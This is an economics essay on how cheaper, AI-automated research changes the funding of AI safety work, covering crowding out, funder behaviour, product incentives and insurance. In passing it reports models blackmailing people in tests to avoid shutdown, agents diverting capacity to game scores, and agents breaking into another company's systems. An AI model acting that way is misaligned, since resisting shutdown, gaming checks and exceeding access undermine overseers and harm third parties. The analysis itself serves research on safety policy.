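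The most expensive neglected project costs ten times as much as the cheapest neglected one, whatever happens to the price of research, so the size of the shortage depends on how many projects there are at each cost level. Suppose 20 projects cost between 1 and 10, another 20 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 1,000, with costs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each group. At first, the parties neglect the cheapest group, and the loss is about 122. After costs fall tenfold, they do those projects and neglect the middle group, and the loss is again about 122. After a second tenfold fall, they neglect the most expensive group, and the loss is the same. After a third, they do all 60 projects and the loss is zero.

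The first part of this sequence matches the case where v′(G) = 1/G, because Cotton-Barratt's assumption that problems vary widely in difficulty also applies here. The last part matches satiation. As long as there are more expensive projects to replace completed ones, cheaper research increases the number of projects done without reducing the number of worthwhile projects left undone. The shortage can persist through several large price cuts and then end with one more, so extrapolating from early experience is risky.

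### The case for a finite list

Safety research would fit the satiation model if it consisted of a limited number of problems that researchers could solve and then leave alone. The strongest evidence for this comes from failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran could not improve beyond a perfect benchmark score, and their best methods came fairly close to that limit for deception and prompt injection. The title of the study's published version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

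Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar result for commercial models in *Alignment is not solved*. In tests, earlier models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic used some additional training data and prompts to address this kind of behavior, which fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and had stayed there when Leike wrote. His evidence comes mainly from audits in which one AI model tests another, a method he calls very imperfect. But if simple fixes work and last, neither society nor a developer that has made them has much reason to fund more research on the same failure.

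Leike also thinks that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. This project would be finite, but completing it would not end the demand for safety research, because the new model would still have to work out how to align systems more capable than itself. In the terms used here, the project would lower c for all the research that followed.

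The danger itself might also be temporary. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab whose systems advance from automating programming to outperforming top experts, then stop improving. Danger rises with capability, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Once capability stops rising, how the lab divides its compute no longer affects the risk, so there is no reason to do more safety research than before. But Gan assumes both the fixed endpoint and the lasting value of early knowledge, and a field would need something like both to have a finite list of problems.

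### The case for growing demand

More capable models can do more damage when they fail, which raises the value of preventing failures. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives his impression that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to keep pace with the higher stakes. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and do not plot data. He also expects alignment work to take many rounds of experiments rather than a single clever idea.

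The effect of higher stakes on the loss depends on how the benefits of research diminish and who bears the added harm. When v′(G) = 1/G, the loss is proportional to b, so doubling every party's stake doubles the loss, however cheap research is. When benefits run out and the parties are already buying, a higher b reduces the loss because each party has more reason to pay. But if the added harm would fall on people who don't pay for research, n rises while the payers' b stays the same. In the satiation example, going from ten equal parties to a hundred makes the loss about twelve times as large. Added harm to people who don't pay is the more worrying possibility for AI, since many of the potential harms fall on third parties.

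Economic growth could also increase demand. According to Gan, in earlier models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies move resources toward safety if the value of additional consumption falls quickly enough. People who already have most of what they want care more about surviving to enjoy it. The assumption Bergstrom criticized, that wealth does not affect demand for public goods, rules out this effect.

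New problems may also appear as fast as researchers solve old ones. Cotton-Barratt considers a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, in which researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. Returns in this model decline more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts, because researchers divide their effort among fewer and fewer problems. He doubts real fields work this way, since work on a field tends to raise more questions than it settles.

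Some research might lose its value. Leike says current methods depend on people being able to understand what a model produces, which will stop being possible for many tasks as models surpass human ability. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level. If methods stopped working, G would fall, and someone would have to pay to rebuild it. Evidence on this is limited and mixed. The methods from Chen and colleagues' experiment carried over to larger models, but the one that Wen and colleagues tried on a commercial model did not. Neither experiment involved a model that its developers could not understand.

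### A growing list of cheap problems

Even if demand for research grows, the shortage may not last. If benefits run out at M units instead of 100, the loss in the ten-party example is 4.05·M·c² for any unit cost c up to 1. After a tenfold fall in cost, M would have to grow a hundredfold to bring the loss back to its old level. Even if every new generation of models made all earlier research useless, the parties would buy nearly the efficient amount again each time, as long as research stayed cheap.

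That condition is the weak point, because a new failure has no benchmark for agents to work toward. People have to adapt even existing benchmarks, because the questions become too easy for more capable models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an analysis of the economics of AI testing, treats a good benchmark as a public good whose social value rises as models become more capable. The cost also rises, because testers have to keep writing harder questions, and whoever pays for a benchmark still receives only a fraction of its value.

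So c may be low for problems that researchers already know how to measure and high for the rest. Satiation seems to best describe known failures in models of roughly today's ability, and for these, cheap agents could bring private provision close to the efficient amount. Turning a failure that nobody can yet measure into a problem that agents can solve is more like the project that costs 4 and is worth 1 to each of ten parties.

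## Who contributes when safety research gets cheaper

The calculations so far used the same unit cost for every party and left out how parties respond to one another's budgets. But research may get cheaper for some parties before others, and a funder may do less when others do more. A price cut for one party can therefore change who pays and even leave that party worse off.

### How one funder's gift affects another's

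Suppose a foundation and an AI developer each have 1 unit of money. Each spends part of it on safety research and keeps the rest, x, for other purposes. Both benefit from the total amount of research, G. Each tries to maximize x·G, so neither wants to end up with only money or only safety. All the figures here are invented.

One more unit of research raises a party's score by x, because G goes up by one. At a unit cost of c, it also lowers the score by c·G, because the party has c less to keep. Each party therefore pays for research until

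x = c·G

If the unit cost is 1 for both, each party gives 0.333 and keeps 0.667. Together they fund 0.667 units of research, and each scores 0.444. If both gave 0.5, they would fund the efficient amount, 1 unit, and each would score 0.5.

If 0.2 of the developer's money moves to the foundation, the foundation raises its gift to 0.533 and the developer cuts its gift to 0.133. The total is still 0.667, and each party still keeps 0.667. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that this does not depend on these numbers or on the formula x·G. A small redistribution of wealth among contributors to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged, a result economists call neutrality.

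Neutrality holds only if the redistribution involves only contributors and leaves all of them contributing, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the research that followed. If redistribution leaves the foundation with 1.5 and the developer with 0.5, for example, the developer gives nothing, the foundation gives 0.75, and the total rises. Cornes and Hartley (2003) add in *Aggregative Public Good Games* that all contributors must face the same unit cost. AI agents could easily make those costs differ.

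The same reasoning applies to public money. Suppose a government taxes the foundation and the developer 0.1 each and spends the 0.2 on safety research. Each party cuts its gift by 0.1, so the public spending crowds out an equal amount of private giving and the total stays at 0.667. The government can raise the total only by taxing each party more than 0.333, when there are no private gifts left to cut. To reach the efficient amount of 1, it would have to tax each party 0.5 and pay for all the research itself.

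New donors add little for the same reason. If n equal givers each have 1 unit of money and the unit cost is 1, they give n/(n + 1) in total, or 0.909 for ten givers. An eleventh giver contributes 0.083, but the total rises by only 0.008 because the other ten cut back. Extra income also adds little under Cornes and Hartley's general formula. If each of ten contributors would spend half of any additional income on the public good, another dollar of income among them raises the total by only an eleventh of a dollar.

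### Giving for its own sake

These predictions fit poorly with how people give. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that under these assumptions the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows, yet many people give to charities such as the American Red Cross. Andreoni proposed that donors also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. Someone else's dollar may do as much for the cause, but it doesn't give the donor the same satisfaction. He concluded in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990) that crowding out should therefore be incomplete, and that moving income to more altruistic people should increase total giving.

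Field studies mostly find that government funding only partly crowds out private giving. *Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision* (Kondo and Glazer, 2016) cites a study of 300 British charities that found no significant crowding out, and an American estimate that each government dollar displaced 28 cents of private giving.

Private information is another possible reason, besides a warm glow. Funders may not know how much other funders care about a cause, and Barbieri and Malueg show that an additional public dollar can then displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of private giving.

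Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested the warm-glow theory in a laboratory. They paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire, and the participant could give money that the Red Cross would use to buy the child books. The experimenters were the only other donors, so they controlled how much the child received from others. For each dollar they took from the participant and added to their own gift, the participant gave 97 cents less when the experimenters' gift was small and 82 cents less when it was large.

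This pattern fits a mixture of motives. As others meet more of the child's needs, the satisfaction of giving, which does not depend on what others give, becomes a larger part of the reason to donate. But Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that this warm glow had, on average, less than a twentieth of the weight of concern for the child. They do not claim that this holds for every charity. Their experiment also varied the size of other people's gifts, not the price of a book, so it provides little evidence on whether donors give more when each dollar buys more.

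Professional funders of safety research may fit the original theory better than ordinary donors do. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its goal is progress on "the most important and neglected problems". When another funder takes up a problem, the problem becomes less neglected, which gives Coefficient Giving a reason to move its money. But it might move the money to another safety project, and then the field as a whole would lose no funding.

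A company that wants a reputation for responsibility has less reason to withdraw, because another donor's gift does nothing for its own name.

### When research gets cheaper for one party

Unit costs are probably not the same for all funders of safety research. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says that developers are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a great deal of compute, which independent researchers often find difficult. Suppose, then, that the foundation's unit cost is 1.5 and the developer's is 1. Each gives 1/c − G units of research, where c is its own unit cost. Adding the two gifts and solving for the total gives

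G = (1/c₁ + 1/c₂) / 3

where c₁ is the foundation's cost and c₂ is the developer's. The formula holds as long as both contribute. The table shows what happens as AI agents lower the foundation's cost while the developer's stays at 1. Gifts are in units of research.

| Foundation's unit cost | Total research | Foundation's gift | Developer's gift | Foundation's score | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
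| 1.5 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.463 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.67 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

When the foundation's cost falls from 1.5 to 1, total research rises by a fifth, but the foundation ends up worse off. If the developer kept giving 0.444, the foundation's score would rise from 0.463 to 0.522. However, the developer cuts its gift because there is now more research than it would have chosen to pay for, and the foundation makes up part of the difference. The foundation then has a fifth more research and a fifth less money for everything else, so its score falls by 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The developer, whose costs haven't changed, gains a lot.

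Economists have found the same effect among countries that contribute to an international public good. Hattori (2005), in *Is Technological Progress Pareto-Improving for a World with Global Public Goods?*, calls technical progress "self-sacrificing" when it harms the country that makes it and benefits others. Lee (2001), in *Effects of Technology Transfers on the Provision of Public Goods*, found that when an advanced country gives a developing country technology for reducing pollution, the giver can end up better off and the recipient worse off.

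Ihori (1996), in *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials*, likewise concluded that a country that produces the public good efficiently does not necessarily have high welfare. In the top row of the table, the developer produces research more cheaply than the foundation, pays for most of it, and has the lower score.

The loss in this example is only 4 percent, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that the parties can partly make up for less safety with more money. Hattori finds that any technical progress benefits every country if the private good and the public good are close complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. For example, if each party's score is the smaller of x and G, the same fall in cost raises both scores from 0.625 to 0.667. A developer that expects a single disaster to destroy its business may be closer to this case.

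The other assumption is that only one party's cost falls. If both costs fall by half, both parties spend the same as before, get twice as much research, and double their scores. Since anyone can rent many of the same models at similar prices, some of the fall in research costs will be shared and therefore harmless.

Once the foundation's cost falls to 0.5, however, the developer gives nothing, so there is no gift left to crowd out and the foundation benefits from every further fall. But it also pays for all the work. At a cost of 0.1, it buys 5 units, half the efficient amount of 10, and the developer's score is twice the foundation's. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the rich bear the burden of providing public goods for the poor, and *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy* (2016) extends the idea to parties that differ in productivity.

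A developer with its own models and chips is more likely than a foundation to reach a cost of 0.1. In that case, the foundation would stop contributing, and the amount of safety research would depend only on the developer's interests.

### Paying the cheaper producer

The foundation can give money to the developer instead of doing the research itself. Suppose its unit cost is 1.5 again, and it gives the developer 0.1 of its money before either decides what to spend on research. The total rises from 0.556 to 0.567, the foundation's score from 0.463 to 0.482, and the developer's from 0.309 to 0.321. Ley, in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, proves that such a transfer to the more productive party benefits everyone, however many contributors there are, if each party's unit cost is constant. If unit costs rise as a party does more, the transfer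 can fail to benefit everyone, because the recipient may lose its advantage as it expands.

OpenAI pays outside researchers for a similar reason. It says that developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that independent teams are important for conceptual and theoretical work. Paying a university group to do theory may therefore cost a developer less than doing the work in-house.

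Transfers can also help when all but one of the parties have stopped contributing. Suppose the last row of the table included another developer in the same position as the first. Both developers would give nothing and score 5. If each pays the foundation 0.1, the foundation has 1.2 to spend and buys 6 units of research instead of 5. The developers' scores rise to 5.4 and the foundation's rises from 2.5 to 3.6. But if only one developer pays, its score falls to 4.95 and the other's rises to 5.5. Faias and colleagues note that such payments need collective action. One form would be a joint fund whose members all agree to pay.

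### Why a lower price is not the same as a matching offer

Another way to get parties to contribute more is for each to cover part of the other's cost. In the earlier case where both have a unit cost of 1, if each agrees to pay half the cost of the other's research, an additional unit costs the party that orders it only 0.5. Both order more, the total rises from 0.667 to the efficient amount of 1, and each party scores 0.5. Faias and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Hal Varian for two contributors, and work by Liu showing that small matching grants always make everyone better off if everyone already contributes.

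If the cost of research fell from 1 to 0.5, each party would pay 0.5 per unit, as under the matching agreement. The parties would buy 1.333 units, more than under the agreement, but the efficient amount would rise to 2. They would still buy only two-thirds of the efficient amount, as they did before the price fell. The matching agreement closes the gap because it lowers what a giver pays without lowering what society pays, whereas cheaper research lowers both.

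### Discovering a method and getting everyone to use it

The examples so far assume that contributions add up, so a unit of research is worth the same whoever pays for it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods of this kind from two others. The level of a best-shot public good depends on the largest contribution, and the level of a weakest-link public good depends on the smallest. For example, a dike protects an island only as well as the dike's lowest stretch allows.

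Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good, one whose supply depends on the best single contribution. Once one team has published a way to make models resist hidden instructions, a second team that finds the same method adds little. The experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar structure, since it counted only the best method for each failure.

Cheap research should work very well for best-shot goods. Suppose that ten parties would each gain 1 from a discovery that any of them could make at a cost of c, which is below 1. Each would rather that somebody else did the work. If they cannot coordinate, each does it with some probability p. Doing the work yields 1 − c for certain, while waiting yields 1 unless all nine others wait too. The parties are willing to leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, which requires

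(1 − p)⁹ = c

At a cost of 0.5, there is a 46 percent chance that nobody makes the discovery. At 0.05 the chance is 3.6 percent, and at 0.005 it is 0.3 percent. Several parties may do the same work, but at these prices the waste is small. (This assumes that everyone can tell whether the discovery is real, which may cost more than making it.)

Getting every developer to use the method is closer to a weakest-link good when users can switch to the least safe model. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models and use the one with the poorest safeguards, so nine careful developers may provide little protection if a tenth is careless. Other failures are more contained. If one developer stops its chatbot from flattering users, those users benefit even if other chatbots do not improve.

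Suppose ten developers would each gain 1 if all of them used a safeguard, and nothing otherwise. Using it costs each developer 0.4, perhaps because it delays releases or makes the model refuse harmless requests. All ten will use it if each expects the others to, but none will if each expects even one of the others to hold out. If one developer's cost is 1.2, it will refuse whatever the others do. Universal use would leave the other nine with a total gain of 5.4 after their own costs. They could pay the holdout the 0.2 it would lose, but each would prefer that someone else paid.

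These are costs of using safeguards, not of researching them, so the developer with a cost of 1.2 would still refuse even if AI agents made discovery free. Research would help only if it found safeguards that were cheaper to use, but Chen and colleagues' winning methods all made models worse at following instructions.

### What funders did in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that uses AI systems to do part of its theoretical and experimental alignment research.

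Another large program is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft helped raise the total to £27 million.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | $108 million base and $52 million conditional on hiring success and compute needs |
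| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | More than $70 million, as its grantmakers recommended | Two years |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68 million, as its grantmakers recommended | Three years, more than double its support over the previous four |
| First 60 projects of the Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | From a £27 million fund | Typically £50,000 to £1 million per project |

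Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and Epoch AI collects data on AI progress. Some organizations have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of the non-profit research organization FAR.AI, including Coefficient Giving and a fund supported by an industry body. Coefficient Giving is the only funder of Resolution for now, and Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results.

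Spending has therefore risen about sixfold in two years at the largest of these funders, while the cost of some research has fallen. If the fall in cost caused the rise, then by the previous section's reasoning the value of additional research falls slowly, and cheaper research makes the loss from underfunding larger. Resolution does give automation as a reason to fund alignment research now, arguing that AI systems have become good enough to make progress on theory. But Coefficient Giving says it increased its spending mainly because it believes very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and it also expects other donors to enter the field. Its budget would probably have grown even if research had not become cheaper.

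In the simple model of crowding out, a funder that expects others to give more gives less itself. Resolution thinks large sums may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from the people who will become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more now so that organizations, which need time to hire and plan, will be ready to use the new money. On this account, its gifts and those of later donors are complements, because money that arrives in two years will accomplish more if the organizations already exist. That is a reason to give early, but Coefficient Giving may still cut back once the other donors have arrived.

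OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is better evidence of additional research, at least in the short run. The company gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and says this let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already approved, without changing how the fund chose them. Reviewers had cut more than 800 applications to a shortlist of 101, so the fund probably did not lack good projects. The original partners had committed their money before OpenAI joined. They could still give less in later rounds, and OpenAI could spend less on its own alignment team, so the net increase in funding may be less than £5.6 million.

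Coefficient Giving tied its $52 million grant to whether Resolution can hire people and use more compute. These conditions do not address free riding. A matching grant would have tied the money to gifts from other donors, so that each dollar they gave brought in more funding. The grant also differs from a prize, which pays for results. The funder seems to expect that people and compute, rather than money, will limit what Resolution can do. It says the whole field is limited in the same way, with more promising projects than people to work on them.

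These announcements cannot show how much crowding out there is, because that depends on what each funder would have given without the others. But crowding out cannot exceed what private parties now give. If the US government spent a tenth of the $310 billion a year that Charles Jones's minimum implies, and Coefficient Giving responded by withdrawing its entire $1 billion, total spending would still rise by about $30 billion. The increase would be smaller if developers also cut their own safety teams.

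## Which safety work becomes profitable first

A developer keeps much more of the benefit from some kinds of safety work than from others. The calculations so far do not include this difference. Because of it, a fall in cost changes the kinds of safety work developers fund as well as the amount.

### Three projects at one price

Suppose a developer is considering three projects that cost the same and would each be worth 100 to society (the numbers are invented). The reliability project would make the developer's chatbot fail less often in ways that customers notice, and the developer would capture 60 of the 100 through extra sales. The audit project would produce tools for inspecting models, but the developer would capture only 10 because competitors and outside evaluators could use them too. The catastrophe project would study rare disasters that mostly harm strangers, so the developer would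 capture only 2.

The developer pays for a project if its own gain covers the cost.

| Cost of each project | What the developer pays for | Net benefit that society misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Nothing | 60 |
| 50 | Reliability | 100 |
| 20 | Reliability | 160 |
| 8 | Reliability and audit | 92 |
| 1 | All three | 0 |

As the cost falls from 80 to 8, the developer takes on the reliability and audit projects, but society's loss from leaving the catastrophe project undone rises from 20 to 92. The developer would not pay for that project until its cost fell by another three-quarters, to 2.

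This matters to a foundation that wants to fund safety work developers wouldn't do themselves. If the audit project costs 20, funding it adds 80 to society's net benefit. If it costs 8, the developer would have done it anyway, so the foundation's money only saves the developer 8. Spending the same money on the catastrophe project would add 92.

The mix changes differently when developers can buy research in small units and each doubling of the quantity adds the same value. A developer then buys each kind in proportion to its captured share divided by its cost. At equal costs, it buys reliability, audit and catastrophe research in the ratio 60:10:2, and a price cut that applies equally to all three leaves this ratio unchanged. If only reliability research becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio becomes 600:10:2. The developer buys as much catastrophe research as before, but it falls from one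 unit in 36 to one in 306. The total number of safety results would rise sharply, with all of the increase in reliability.

### What customers will pay for

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or third parties, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very large (above $100 million). Harm to a customer who follows a chatbot's bad advice is a small, frequent accident. If a model under test copied itself to other servers and committed major cybercrimes, the accident would be large and would hurt third parties.

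Competition gives developers a strong reason to prevent frequent accidents. The article's example is hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Unreliable models are hard to use in areas such as core financial operations, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Preventing a disaster that may never happen brings no comparable advantage, and a startup that must grow quickly to keep its investors has more to fear from falling behind than from such a disaster.

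However, developers profit from preventing harm to their customers only if the customers notice the harm. Users can compare published hallucination scores, but most probably do not know how a company uses their data. Chatbots have also slowly reinforced some users' delusions, and a person in that position is unlikely to complain. The developer may therefore capture little of the benefit from preventing these harms, even though the victims are its own customers.

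The evidence that developers neglect rare disasters is suggestive but thin. The article cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety research, that share hardly changed, but fewer people chose "much more". This fits the view that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not returns.

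### A partial overlap with what agents do well

AI research agents do best on failures that somebody can already score, and developers have good reason to develop metrics for the failures that customers complain about. Work on these failures has become cheaper, and developers capture a large share of its benefits, so private spending on it should respond quickly.

However, the agents that Chen and colleagues ran were much better at reducing deception and prompt injection than hallucination and sycophancy. Customers tend to discover hallucinations when they check an answer, but they may never discover a successful deception. Some users may like a flattering chatbot, so fixing sycophancy could reduce the developer's sales. The results come from different tests and rank the failures only roughly, but they do not suggest that agents are best at whatever customers value most.

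Cheap labor could matter a great deal for a middle group of safety work, such as jailbreak resistance. Researchers can measure how often jailbreaks succeed, but many of the people a jailbroken model could harm have no relationship with the developer. The developer therefore captures only part of the benefit of preventing jailbreaks, but the research now costs so little that this part may be enough to justify it.

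Research on rare catastrophes has neither advantage, because its beneficiaries do not pay for it and nobody can reliably score work on a disaster that has not happened. Agents did poorly on open-ended questions, so the full cost of this work has probably fallen least. If the reliability project now costs 8 and the catastrophe project still costs 80, the developer would need 40 times its present share for the catastrophe project to pay for itself.

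### How cheap labor changes the developer's share

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer's share of the benefit stays fixed as the cost falls. But cheap labor also helps competitors copy a result, which reduces what the original developer earns from it.

Suppose a safety method brings in 5 a month in extra profit until rivals match it. If T is the number of months that takes and c is the cost of the research, the developer pays for the research when

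5·T ≥ c

At first, the research costs 80 and rivals need 12 months to copy it, so the developer would capture only 60 and does not go ahead. If AI agents cut the cost to 8 and copying time stays the same, the project becomes very profitable. If agents also cut copying time tenfold, to 1.2 months, the developer would capture only 6, and the project remains unprofitable. When copying time falls by the same factor as research cost, the lower cost does not increase the private incentive.

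Once a safety method exists, faster copying benefits the public because more models become safer sooner, but it weakens the incentive to develop such methods. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets, so published safety methods should be especially prone to spillovers. A developer can preserve its lead by keeping its method secret, but then the method doesn't protect other developers' users.

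Cheap labor can also increase the developer's share by making it easier to use a finding in many products. Suppose the audit tools earn 10 in one product and would earn 10 in each of five others, but adapting them costs 15 in engineers' time per product. The developer then uses them in only the first product. If agents can do each adaptation for 1.5, the developer uses the tools in all six products and earns 60, less 7.5 for the adaptations, which makes the audit project nearly as profitable as the reliability project.

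Such transfers do not always work. The best chat method in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was only about half as effective on coding. A non-profit group with no products gains nothing from this effect. Cheap labor should therefore raise the private return most for large developers that keep their methods in-house, and least for small groups that publish.

### Safety training for one product or for all of them

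Even for failures that customers notice, a company earns more from making its own product safer than from making a shared model safer. Tsoy derives this for a market in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much further training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit of output is

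a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's, both measured in examples. The cost that remains even with perfect training is a, and the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent is b. The number β sets how quickly accidents fall as training grows. The provider's general examples are assumed to suit each firm less well than its own, which is why the model includes ρ, a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is one-half, 100 examples from the provider do as much for a firm as 10 of its own.

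Firms reduce their own training by exactly the amount that the provider's training replaces, until they do none. Their incentive to train depends on how closely they compete. If ten firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training halves the preventable accident cost (β = 1), Tsoy's formulas give each product twice as much safety training as would maximize the industry's profit. That is about 3 percent more than would maximize market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus what consumers gain from the products. With three firms, competition is weaker and the products have about 9 percent less training than would maximize market welfare.

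The provider recovers only part of the gain from its training through fees, so it does too little. Suppose it can bargain for half of each firm's gain, ρ is one-half, and the ten firms still do some training themselves. The provider then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry and for market welfare if the firms pay a subscription, and about a sixth if they pay by the token.

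Tsoy does not discuss what happens to these fractions when safety work gets cheaper, but the formulas imply that they stay the same. If training becomes cheaper for both the provider and the firms, the provider does no more of it. The firms value the provider's training because it saves them from doing their own, which is now cheaper too. When the cost halves, the total training behind each product rises by about 41 percent, and the firms do all of the additional training. Under these formulas, cheap labor makes individual products safer but does not make the shared model safer.

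The result changes if costs fall mainly for the provider. The provider eventually does so much training that the firms stop doing any. In the ten-firm example with subscriptions, it then does about two-thirds of the training that would maximize market welfare, and further cost reductions do not raise this fraction.

Making the provider liable for accidents may not help either. Tsoy finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider leaves safety training unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability encourages training by making accidents more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces the gain from training.

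All this applies only to small, frequent errors that more training reliably reduces. Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, that adopting AI gives each of them only a modest advantage, and that more safety training does not make a model less useful. The last assumption was not true of Chen and colleagues' winning methods. Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds this harm and finds that the best amount of safety training can rise or fall. It falls if much of the harm cannot be trained away, because safer products sell more and so cause more of that harm.

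### Paying to control one's own agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies accidents that spread from one firm to another, unlike those in Tsoy's model. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents. An agent values the firm's profit, but also a score that it can earn without doing anything useful, for instance by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. It therefore diverts some capacity to earning that score.

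The more capacity all agents divert, the more likely it is that a common loss will destroy part of everyone's output. One of Pinter's examples of harm that extends beyond one company is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Pinter separates three reasons why the private return to AI capacity differs from the social return:

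- The price wedge: if all firms add capacity, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then earns less profit, so agents divert more.
- The incentive wedge: a higher risk of a common loss reduces the profit a firm expects to keep but does not reduce the agent's score, so diversion becomes still more attractive.
- The direct-risk wedge: more diversion makes the common loss itself more likely.

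Each firm takes wages and the common risk as given, so it ignores all three. As a result, firms in Pinter's baseline economy install too much AI. In one illustration, they choose a capacity of 1 when about 0.86 would be best. With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. If makers of consumer devices add AI capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw the agents in software companies back to useful work.

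These wedges lead to too much AI capacity, whereas the usual problem in safety research is too little investment. Pinter's analysis comes closest to safety spending in an extension where firms buy verification, such as hidden tests that deny an agent credit for code that does not work. A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents, so verification is profitable up to a point.

Without a common risk, firms buy slightly too much verification. When they all verify more, production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. A small coordinated cut would leave people better off. With a common risk, verification also protects everyone else, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Pinter's result on the mix of spending is clearer. Welfare rises if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays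 about the same, agents divert less, and the common loss becomes less likely.

Firms in both Pinter's and Tsoy's models will therefore pay for safety that protects their own profits, sometimes more than is good for them as a group, while undervaluing the protection it gives others. But Pinter's firms pay to control their own agents, not to produce methods that others can copy, so the model cannot show how much shared safety research a market would supply. The verification results hold only for small changes from the firms' own best choice.

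The size of the effects is also uncertain. To choose plausible values, Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply little diversion and little added danger from the common risk. These answers are weak evidence of how real agents behave, and Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory.

### Insurers as a joint buyer of safety research

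An insurer that covers many developers could have a reason to fund research that no developer would fund alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws this idea from American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that researches safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

The institute studies, among other things, headlights that do not dazzle oncoming drivers. A car manufacturer cannot charge much for such headlights because the people they protect are in other cars. An insurer that covers a large part of the market saves money when there are fewer crashes, whichever driver would have been at fault. Insurers also have little interest in which manufacturer sells the most cars.

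Suppose ten developers would each capture 2 from the catastrophe project. None of them would pay 8 for it alone, but a mutual insurer owned by the ten developers could pay the 8 and save them 20 in total. The insurer would in effect be a joint venture on safety research, and no member could benefit without paying its premium.

According to the article, AI developers are unlikely to set this up unprompted, since the firms most confident that nothing will go wrong are the least likely to buy insurance. It recommends that governments require insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialized insurer or mutual. It also recommends barring a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

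Insurers would still capture only part of the social benefit. The article estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. An insurer liable for $20 billion of a $500 billion disaster would count only 4 percent of the damage when deciding how much research to fund. It would pay nothing for harm that the law does not require developers to compensate, and developers cannot insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose.

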